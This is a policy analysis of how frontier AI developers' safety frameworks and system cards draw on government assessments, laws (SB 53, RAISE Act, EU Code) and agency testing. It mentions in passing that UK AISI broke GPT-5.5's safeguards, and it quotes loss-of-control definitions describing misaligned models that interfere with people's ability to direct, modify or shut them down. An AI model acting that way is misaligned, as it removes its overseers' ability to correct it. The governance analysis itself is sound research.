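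OpenAI's point about secrecy is also a reason for concern, because a company that can't study nuclear weapons properly can't rule out that its model would help someone build one, perhaps by combining facts that are harmless separately. NNSA could answer that question for Claude through its arrangement with Anthropic. Anthropic has described the resulting classifier, but not what NNSA found about the models in its year of testing.

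### Why there may be nothing to cite

NNSA's list passes the main test for a shaping influence because the classifier would have no stated basis without it. But Anthropic can name only the agency, because there is no public document with a title, date and page numbers that readers could look up.

Secret advice can easily have this effect. Suppose that an official knows of one dull manufacturing step that has held up several weapons programmes. The official gives Fernhill, the invented developer, a list of ten subjects on which its model should not give detailed help, without saying which one matters most or why. Fernhill builds a filter around the list. The advice determines what the filter blocks, but Fernhill may understand that advice less well than the official does. If Fernhill published the list to justify its filter, it would show attackers which subjects to look into.

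Governments can also change a release without giving a company any findings to report. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for those models' system card, records that access to both stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive. The suspension notice was on Anthropic's launch announcement, and the system card stayed online, so a search of system cards for government citations could easily miss the intervention.

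A company may also restrict a model for its own reasons. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the large increase in the model's capabilities. UK AISI had access to the model, according to Transformer. That access does not show that the institute's findings led to the decision, even though both the findings and the decision concerned dangerous cyber abilities.

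### What an outside reader can check

Readers can compare dates to see whether a safeguard changed after a government test, and they can check a company's account against anything the agency has published. UK AISI publishes some assessments on its website, including one of Kimi K3 that it carried out with CAISI. It has also found that GPT-5.5 exceeded the agency's earlier estimates of how fast cyber abilities were growing, so the high scores in OpenAI's card have support from outside the company.

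| Evidence | What a reader can check | What a reader can't check |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's cyber scores | Whether they fit the institute's own publications; the probable number of tasks | The tasks themselves |
| CAISI's biology result | Which versions it tested and which model it used for comparison | The scenarios, the scores and any narrower increase |
| GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards | That UK AISI could not verify the final version | Whether they would resist a new jailbreak |
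| NNSA's nuclear classifier | Whether the three published percentages are consistent | The warning signs, the prompts and the accuracy in real use |

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. The researchers did not evaluate the models. This kind of comparison can show, for instance, that a test has disappeared from a company's cards, but not why.

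Comparing public documents cannot show whether an agency would have described its findings the same way. CAISI might consider "no broad increase" a fair summary, or it might have wanted to add a warning.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The best argument for secrecy is that a precise account of a dangerous ability can be dangerous. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards, leaving out details that might help attackers. Meta also withholds the full list of its safeguards because disclosure would weaken them. The argument is stronger for nuclear weapons, because nobody can take back a published secret and those who would gain most from it include governments with money and laboratories.

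Secrecy can also make more testing possible. NNSA would not have spent a year testing Claude if it had been required to publish its questions. A company may be more willing to provide a version of its model that rarely refuses requests if the agency keeps the results confidential, although this gives the company some power over what the public learns.

The case against secrecy is that the company decides what to report and has a commercial interest in the results. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a related criticism of Anthropic's security claims about a model it had withheld from the public. In the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she notes that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated security tools. She argues that withholding the model supports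 the company's careful image while preventing experts from checking its claims.

Her criticism applies less well to models that a government body has tested, because at least one outsider has seen the evidence. But that helps the public only if the outsider can speak freely or the company fully reports the outsider's findings. Hashim could object to GPT-5.5 because OpenAI disclosed, in half a sentence, that UK AISI couldn't verify the final safeguards. Without that disclosure, readers would have known only that the institute found a problem and that OpenAI responded.

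The risk of helping attackers justifies keeping the questions, scenarios and warning signs secret. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of scenarios, how much time the testers had, whether they checked the final version, or whether the agency approved the company's summary, because an attacker could do little with these details. OpenAI already publishes several of them for SecureBio and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, so it could probably do the same for CAISI if the agency agreed.

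## Laws and agreements that tell developers what to refer to

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they use standards, but neither requires them to cite a government risk assessment. The European Union's Code of Practice comes closer to such a requirement, because companies that sign it promise to consider information from certain official bodies when they list a model's risks. They don't have to cite that information in public or explain any disagreement with it.

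### California's duty to describe standards

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

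The law doesn't name any standards or define the term. It also requires a description of the company's approach, so a developer could arguably comply by writing that it had considered NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and kept its own procedure. A document like the NCSC's 2025 cyber assessment makes judgements about attackers and sets no requirements, so it isn't a standard in the ordinary sense. A developer could still cite it when explaining its capability thresholds, another of the ten subjects.

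A large developer risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about complying with it. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The risk of a penalty gives a company's lawyers a reason to write that a framework is "informed by" a standard, since a claim to follow the standard would be easier to disprove.

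In its own findings, the legislature cited the governor's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which it said reflects advances that could pose catastrophic risks. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review recent evidence every year and recommend whether to change which models and companies the law covers. The Office of Emergency Services must also produce an anonymised annual report on safety incidents. Developers could use that report as evidence of what goes wrong, but the law doesn't tell them to.

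SB 53 can make a federal document binding in one situation. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal guidance on reporting safety incidents, and a developer may then choose to follow that guidance instead of the state's reporting rules. A developer that chooses the federal guidance and doesn't meet its standard violates California law. The provision doesn't cover guidance on threats or testing.

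### New York's version

The RAISE Act imposes a nearly identical duty. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under it (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It is unclear whether the office will use this power to name particular standards.

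An earlier version might have given government assessments more weight. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes the earlier version as requiring reasonable safeguards and barring the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. A court applying such a rule could have asked whether a company acted reasonably in ignoring an official warning. The group, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, also wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce standards.

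New York then replaced the text. In the findings of the amended bill, published by the New York State Senate, the legislature says that it intends to create more transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. California's findings include nearly the same statements.

### What signatories of the EU Code promise

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is optional because companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025) reports that Anthropic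 and OpenAI said they would sign, while Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties.

Signatories start by listing the risks that could come from a model. They must consider "model-independent" information, such as research that applies to several models, and information about the model itself and similar ones. They must also consider relevant information from the EU's AI Office, its Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, or another initiative that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. This applies whether these bodies publish the information or send it to the company directly.

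Of the three laws and codes, this last duty comes closest to requiring a developer to respond to a government assessment. It applies only to certain sources, so it doesn't cover the US Department of Homeland Security's report on AI and CBRN threats unless one of those bodies passes it on. A signatory might still find the report through its own search for model-independent information.

The Code also requires signatories to use model-independent information when they design tests. Suppose Fernhill, the invented developer, has signed the Code, and the Scientific Panel publishes a finding that novices with chat models fail most often at keeping cell cultures alive. Fernhill should consider the finding when it models biological risk and designs its biological tests, and might add a task on cell culture. Its list of risks doesn't change, because biological weapons are already on it.

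Outsiders might never learn whether it did. Fernhill would describe its process in a report to the AI Office and keep a record of its key decisions in case the office asked for it. It would have to publish only a summary, and only if publication was necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Optional way to comply with the AI Act |
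| What developers must refer to or consider | Standards and best practices | Standards and best practices | Model-independent information and information from certain official bodies |
| Duty to cite a government risk assessment | None | None | None |
| Where a reader could see the result | Published framework | Published framework | Public summary, if the company has to publish one |

The Code is more specific about who might steal a model than the NCSC's judgements about "threat actors" are. A signatory's security goal has to cover non-state attackers from outside the company, described as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. This description is exact enough that a developer could use it directly to design a security test.

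Signatories must also report how far their security measures align with international standards or other guidance. The Code gives RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example. Google DeepMind was already using RAND's security levels in February 2025, five months before the Code came out, so the Code probably followed industry practice here.

### How little text the duties require

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework written for these laws could look like. In the November 2025 version, METR marks which passages come from the EU Code and which come from SB 53. METR writes in one sentence that the framework aims to meet or exceed both sets of requirements, and quotes California's duty on standards in a footnote to that sentence. The European duty to consider official information takes up one bullet point. A company could plausibly deal with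 both duties in about fifty words, though METR warns that the example may not comply fully and isn't its recommendation.

OpenAI does so almost as briefly in its Frontier Governance Framework, which mentions ISO 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and industry best practices. These match the three items in California's SB 53. The law is probably the reason for these mentions, because OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework, which came out five months before the governor signed SB 53, has no equivalent passage.

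Other parts of OpenAI's legal framework follow the laws even more closely. Its definitions of cyber and CBRN risks match the Code's almost word for word. Its definition of loss of control combines the Code's phrase about being unable to "direct, modify, or shut down" a model with California's list of crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft.

OpenAI also adopts a version of California's threshold for catastrophe. In the legal framework, severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, far below the figures in the Preparedness Framework. California also counts serious injuries towards the 50. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would meet the state's threshold but not OpenAI's, though OpenAI's wording allows for other severe harms.

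The lower figure had little effect on OpenAI's top two biological tiers. They still match the Preparedness Framework's thresholds, even though the harm they are meant to prevent can now be much smaller.

Anthropic also keeps its legal and voluntary documents separate. In December 2025, it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and describes what the company thinks best practice should be. Anthropic has to meet California's duty on standards in the compliance framework, so it can leave standards out of the voluntary policy.

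Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, but none on standards. Anthropic dropped version 2.2's references to official security guidance after it published the compliance framework, which may be partly because the two documents cover different things.

Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, that it has ISO 42001 certification and works with NIST to strengthen the AI Risk Management Framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention the certification or the work with NIST.

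The two Anthropic documents also cover different risks. When Anthropic announced the compliance framework, it listed cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and sabotage and loss of control. The voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks or for radiological and nuclear weapons. The laws can lead a company to assess a risk that its voluntary policy leaves out.

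### Harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is a good test of the laws' influence, because companies disagreed about it and the two main legal texts treat it differently. The EU Code lists it as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It describes manipulation as strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include it. The Californian law could cover an AI system that stole money by deception without meaningful human oversight, but it would not cover one that changed voters' opinions.

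OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in the version that the Future of Life Institute dates to 15 April 2025. At the time, the EU was still drafting the Code, and California's law was five months away. That version's new criteria plausibly explain the change, because shifts in public opinion are hard to measure and usually slow.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. On 22 September, Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. In their announcement, Flynn and colleagues attribute the addition to the company's own research on how generative AI manipulates people, and don't mention the Code.

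Some of the wording suggests that the company had the Code in mind. Both texts use the term "harmful manipulation" and refer to high stakes and to effects that build up over repeated interactions. In the same announcement, Flynn and colleagues describe misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, which is nearly the Code's wording for loss of control. This is good evidence that someone at Google DeepMind had read the Code or a draft of it, but weaker evidence that the company wouldn't have added manipulation without the Code, since the research may have come first.

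The law explains Anthropic's change better. In December 2025, the list of risks in Anthropic's compliance framework didn't include manipulation. By 23 July 2026, ten days before the Commission could start enforcing the rules, Anthropic's Transparency Hub described the framework as covering it. The thresholds in the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy still didn't cover it. If Anthropic had simply become more worried about manipulation, it would probably have changed that policy as well.

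OpenAI covered manipulation again in May 2026, but only in the framework it wrote to comply with the law. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, left manipulation out of its April 2026 framework.

| Date | Change | Does the law explain it? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion | No | The Code was unfinished |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | Perhaps partly | It credits its own research, but some wording matches the Code |
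| Between December 2025 and July 2026 | Anthropic adds it to its description of the compliance framework | Very probably | The voluntary policy still has no threshold for it |
| May 2026 | OpenAI includes it in its legal framework | Almost certainly | The framework's stated purpose is to meet legal requirements |
| June 2026 | xAI names it as a main risk domain | Yes | A footnote credits the Code |

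A government risk assessment may have influenced the Code's list of risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the Code's working groups and also led the *International AI Safety Report*. The Code says its list takes "international approaches" into account but doesn't name any. If the report influenced the list, its findings could have reached company frameworks without being cited at any stage.

### OpenAI's doubts about testing for manipulation

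OpenAI's legal framework names harmful manipulation as a risk but sets no capability levels for it. The company estimates the severity and probability of harm for cyberattacks, CBRN and loss of control, but describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and still at an early stage. It also believes monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

Signatories to the Code also promise to define measurable tiers for each of the four listed risks. The tiers are based on a model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier that the model hasn't reached. Signatories promise to run state-of-the-art tests and to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. A company may use other criteria instead of tiers only for additional risks that it identifies itself.

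OpenAI's published text therefore appears to fall short. It may be incomplete, because OpenAI describes it as a public summary and the AI Office receives a company's full framework. OpenAI could also argue that monitoring is equally good, since the Code says other methods deserve recognition if a company can show they achieve equal or better safety.

OpenAI's argument is reasonable for influence operations, in which a group uses many accounts to spread a message. The harm depends on how many people the campaign reaches, and a company may be able to see from its users' activity that the accounts are working together. A laboratory test can't easily reproduce these conditions, and the codeword game that xAI reported, for instance, is very different from changing an election.

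The case is weaker when the target is one person. The Code also covers the manipulation of people who make important decisions, which might happen in a single long conversation that looks ordinary to a monitoring system. Monitoring also finds a problem only after people have started using the model. A trial before release could compare how often volunteers change their minds after talking to the model and to a skilled human. It wouldn't measure the effect on a whole society, but it could show whether a new model was much more persuasive than the last one.

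No official assessment resolves this disagreement, because the Code doesn't specify how persuasive a model would have to be to cause a catastrophe. A developer that cited the Code could justify including the risk but would have to set its own threshold.

### American agreements without a public text

In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to create a framework for reviewing frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and the benchmarking process used to decide this may be classified.

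OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to the resulting voluntary framework at the White House on 4 August. Developers can give the government a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release, and officials from several agencies review it. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

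The administration didn't plan to publish the framework, so a developer could state that its model had been through the review but couldn't refer readers to a threshold or a finding. The term "covered frontier model" would also tell readers little, because they couldn't look up what a model has to do to qualify.

The framework appears not to cover models with openly available weights, including the Chinese models on which CAISI has published detailed evaluations. A developer can therefore cite more official information about a Chinese competitor's model than about the standard the government applies to the developer's own models.

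Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the secrecy, arguing that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, also objected, fearing that a private process would become an arbitrary licensing system. Both objections would be somewhat weaker if the government published the criteria and kept only the test questions secret.

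Other laws may reveal a little of this process. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model. It doesn't define "third-party", but a government review might count. Developers can omit details to protect national security, but they must describe and justify the omission as far as those concerns allow. Signatories of the EU Code must tell the AI Office whether input from outsiders, including governments, informed a decision to release a model, so European officials could learn more about the effect of an American review than the American public does.

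The companies' next agreement with the administration was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards would probably be process guidance, and if the government publishes them, developers could cite them in their Californian frameworks as national standards.

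## Do the citations change what is tested?

None of the official documents cited by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI led to a visible change in the companies' tests. In two cases, official material that came directly from an agency did change a safeguard. UK AISI broke the safeguards on GPT-5.5, and NNSA helped Anthropic build a nuclear classifier.

### The cases side by side

The last four columns give the results of the four checks that help to tell shaping citations from decorative ones.

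| Developer | Official material | Risk domain | Job | Passage named | At a decision | Deletion matters | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CDC "Class A" | Biological | Set a threshold | Category only | Yes | At the margin | None visible |
| OpenAI | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | All | Context, perhaps compliance | No | No | No | None visible |
| OpenAI | Californian and EU AI law | All | Legal compliance | No | Yes | Yes, for scope | None visible in tests |
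| OpenAI | UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards | Cyber | Supply evidence | Result described | Yes | Yes | Safeguards changed |
| Anthropic | State Department report | Novel weapons | Supply evidence | Nine pages | Yes | Partly | None visible |
| Anthropic | NNSA's warning signs | Nuclear | Define a safeguard | No public document | Yes | Yes | New classifier and test set |
| Google DeepMind | UK *Emerging processes* | All | Context | No | No | No | None visible |
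| Meta | No document, only "engagements with governments" | All it covers | Context | No | Yes | No | Unknown |
| xAI, 2025 | Three lists of pathogens and chemicals | Biological and chemical | Define a safeguard | Lists named | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| xAI, December 2025 | California's definition of catastrophic risk | All | Set the focus | Definition | Yes | Yes | None visible in tests |
| xAI, June 2026 | EU Code of Practice | All | Choose risk domains | Chapter | Yes | Yes | None published |

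Several citations supply something the company's document would lack without them, but had no visible effect on testing. Most of them concern an early step, such as deciding which risks to cover or how much harm counts as severe. The company then chooses its own tasks and pass marks, so xAI could adopt California's definition of catastrophe without changing its benchmarks.

Companies cite official sources most often on biological and chemical weapons, but these sources are mainly lists of dangerous agents, and the tests come from SecureBio and other private groups. There is almost nothing official to cite on nuclear weapons, although this is where officials are most closely involved. In cybersecurity, none of the five companies' frameworks cites an official assessment of attackers, and governments contribute mainly by testing models.

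For manipulation, the EU Code gives companies a reason to include the risk but no threshold. One effect of the Code had appeared by March 2026, when Anthropic's compliance framework already covered manipulation, with two tiers that the company called exploratory (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026). For loss of control, official influence consists mostly of UK AISI's tests of how models behave and legal wording in OpenAI's framework.

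Whether a citation changes what is tested depends as much on the kind of document cited as on the domain. The five companies' frameworks do not cite any government assessment of AI risk. Official lists helped define thresholds and safeguards. Process guidance mostly had little practical effect, except for the EU Code's list of risks and the NIST security requirements that xAI adopted.

### Why developers cite so little

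Government assessments may be too general to use, but that doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. If it were, developers would still cite the specific ones, as they cite specific material from elsewhere, such as RAND's security levels. But neither OpenAI nor Meta used UK AISI's protocol-writing trial, which was specific enough to copy. The companies also don't cite general assessments to justify covering a risk at all, though a general assessment would be enough for that.

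Another possible explanation is that developers have newer evidence. If so, they would be unlikely to cite old official documents, but the ones they cite are old. Google DeepMind links to guidance from 2023, Anthropic uses forecasts from 2020, and OpenAI refers to a CDC category from around 2000. The explanation works better for cyber capabilities, where a company's tests of an unreleased model are usually the latest evidence available, although those tests can't show who is planning an attack.

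A third possibility is that the same experts advise both sides, so official findings reach companies without a citation. If so, the same names would appear on both sides, and the same distinctive findings in both sets of documents. Shared names are easy to find. Five developers reviewed the *International AI Safety Report*, and xAI credited NIST staff with help on its biological safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* discloses that the nonprofit SaferAI helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, and SaferAI's Malcolm Murray was also one of the writers of the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Matching findings are much harder to find, and the clearest uncited borrowing is legal wording from the EU Code rather than a judgement about attackers.

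If governments influence companies through meetings or classified channels, we would expect companies to name agencies but not documents, and to change something after the contact. Anthropic's work with NNSA fits both patterns. OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, fits the second. Amazon's framework promises to partner with governments to improve the company's awareness of threats, but gives no details. Such influence best explains the work on nuclear weapons and probably explains some of the biological work. It doesn't explain why companies leave out public documents, since a company given a secret briefing on hackers could still cite NCSC's published assessment.

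Companies may prefer to set their own terms, in which case they would keep official definitions out of any document they could write freely. Anthropic's two frameworks allow a fairly direct comparison. In its compliance framework, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic counts harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it has two tiers for cyberattacks. In its voluntary policy, it reserves "catastrophic risk" for far more extreme harm and has no cyber threshold. Anthropic wrote both for largely the same models, so the legal duty is the most likely reason for the difference.

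Other cases support the same conclusion. xAI dropped all five of the 2025 citations that had shaped its testing, and Anthropic and Meta removed references to the Seoul commitments. Companies do accept terms from RAND and SecureBio, but neither organization can fine them or order them to withhold a model.

This explanation fits more of the cases than the others do, but it is also the hardest to disprove, because a company that cites a government voluntarily still chooses its own terms. The best evidence against it would be a developer adopting an official judgement that made its own release harder to justify, and none of the frameworks contains an example. The nearest case is OpenAI's admission that UK AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

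### The Frontier Model Forum as a channel

Official findings could also reach companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum would have to cite a government assessment in its technical reports, and a member would then have to adopt the finding without naming the source.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) cites two government documents only for their definitions of a catastrophe, and takes no judgement about AI from either. The UK's National Risk Register uses the term for an event that kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency refers to "extraordinary levels" of casualties, damage or disruption but gives no figure.

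The Forum's example of large-scale economic damage is tens of billions of dollars, which is close to the British figure. Its members don't seem to have adopted that amount. OpenAI had set the level at hundreds of billions in its Preparedness Framework two months earlier, and Anthropic's compliance framework uses the $1 billion from Californian law.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on cyber risks recommends industry sources for threat modelling, including MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and the security company Mandiant's annual report on real intrusions. The government sources it cites are an FBI page on a computer worm from 1988, the Seoul commitments, and tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart. None of them assesses which attackers will gain most from AI. The report would have been a better place for official findings about AI, since NCSC had published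 a detailed assessment nine months earlier.

The members' thresholds are further evidence that NCSC's views did not reach them through the Frontier Model Forum. NCSC expected capable states to benefit most in advanced operations. The Forum found that its members' frameworks mostly concern less skilled attackers and generally don't discuss the most skilled and best-resourced ones, who might do the most harm. Amazon's threshold, for example, refers to someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. Microsoft is a partial exception, because its highest level also covers a "well-resourced and expert actor". NCSC also expected novices to become more capable, so the companies' focus fits part of its assessment.

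### What independent reviews measured

Independent reviewers have examined where frameworks get their risks and thresholds, but none counted citations of government documents. The reviewers' scores measure how completely a company describes its risk management.

The most detailed review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scores 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. One researcher made the initial assessments for most criteria, another made those for governance, and two more checked the results. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. In risk identification, the median was 16% and OpenAI scored highest, at 32%.

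Three of the criteria bear on government assessments:

- Companies get extra credit for naming the literature behind their choice of risks, but an academic paper counts as much as an official report.
- On whether companies consult the public or seek regulators' guidance about how much risk to accept, eleven scored 0% and Google DeepMind scored 10%.
- On whether their risk indicators track changes in the outside world, which is NCSC's subject, six scored 0% and none scored above 50%.

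The overall scores reveal almost nothing about official influence, because these criteria carry so little weight. The criterion on consultation counts for half of a section that makes up 20% of a larger section, which is 35% of one of four equal parts:

0.50 × 0.20 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.00875

A company that went from ignoring regulators to consulting them perfectly would gain less than one percentage point. The researchers also looked only at frameworks, not at the system cards where government tests appear, and they used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework.

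The Future of Life Institute's 2025 indicator on risk identification describes five companies' frameworks alongside the EU Code and gives no scores. It lists commissioned research, experts, forecasters and talks with other companies, but not governments, among the sources Anthropic used to choose its priorities at the time. The institute found no formal method behind Google DeepMind's choice of risks.

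For the 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. They gave Anthropic a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Each grade combines risk identification with thresholds, safeguards and governance, and the experts chose their own weights, so the index has no separate grade for the sources a company uses. The Future of Life Institute also used xAI's August 2025 framework, which xAI had replaced in December, and left out the legal framework that OpenAI published in late May.

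*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a qualitative study led from the University of Oxford, compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. It found that companies usually start from a fixed list of risks, whereas the standards describe how to look for risks. Companies also rarely justified their thresholds. The study names Anthropic as one of the most explicit because it had modelled its levels loosely on US biosafety levels. That reference changed none of Anthropic's thresholds or tests, so the other companies had evidently explained very little about theirs.

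Ziosi and colleagues recommend that companies refer to existing thresholds from other fields where available. In aviation, the accepted limit for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers can design and test parts to meet such a limit. California's figure of 50 deaths is less useful for design and testing because it sets a level of harm but not how often that harm would be acceptable.

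The reviews are less independent than they look. SaferAI's researchers wrote the 12-company study, SaferAI supplied indicators and evidence for the 2026 index, and three of its staff helped write the Oxford comparison. Agreement among the reviews may partly reflect one organisation's view of good risk management.

The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report includes a table of the benchmarks that Forum members cite. This is the nearest thing to a citation count, though it covers tests rather than government assessments. The table lists nine benchmarks, and the Forum describes the list as incomplete. Three companies cite Cybench, three cite SWE-bench Verified, and each of the other seven is cited by one company.

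### Whether a citation matters

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes two purposes of a framework: helping a company develop its own methods and letting outsiders hold it to account. A citation does little for the methods if the staff have already read the source, but it can do much more for accountability.

The best argument for citing government assessments is that developers make assumptions their own tests can't check, such as whether criminals or states are more likely to misuse a model. If OpenAI cited the NCSC for its view of attackers, readers could compare that view with the NCSC's assessment and ask what OpenAI would change when the NCSC updated its projections. Without a source, readers can't easily tell when the company's view is out of date.

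An outside assessment could also reveal a danger that builds up gradually. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for cases where each new model adds only a little risk compared with what is already available, but the increases add up. If each release raised an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one, the chance would nearly double after seven releases (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95), although every developer could truthfully report an increase of only 10%. A government that assessed the total risk against a fixed starting point would notice the cumulative increase, and a developer that had tied its threshold to that assessment would have to respond.

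The best opposing argument is that a test's quality depends on its tasks, participants, comparison group and pass mark. OpenAI got much better evidence about GPT-6 Astra when it rebuilt ExploitBench with newer software vulnerabilities, and credits no government document for the idea. UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 also improved the safeguards, though it gave OpenAI no report to cite.

A duty to cite could also make matters worse. Companies already mention NIST's framework with no visible effect on their tests, and they could treat government risk assessments the same way. Following the government doesn't guarantee good safety work either. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have signed safety commitments from a research institute under China's industry ministry, but had published no frameworks of their own. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described relying entirely on government guidance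 for highly advanced AI as "complete passivity".

The argument against citation is convincing for measurements, because OpenAI doesn't need a government's support for a score that others can reproduce. The argument is weaker for judgements about who will attack, how likely an attack is and how much risk is acceptable, because better testing of the model won't settle those questions.

A citation can be useful even if the developer disagrees with the government. For example, Google DeepMind could cite NCSC's judgement about capable states and explain why its own security recommendation for cyber still focuses on other attackers. NCSC and other experts could then challenge its reasons before anyone steals a model.
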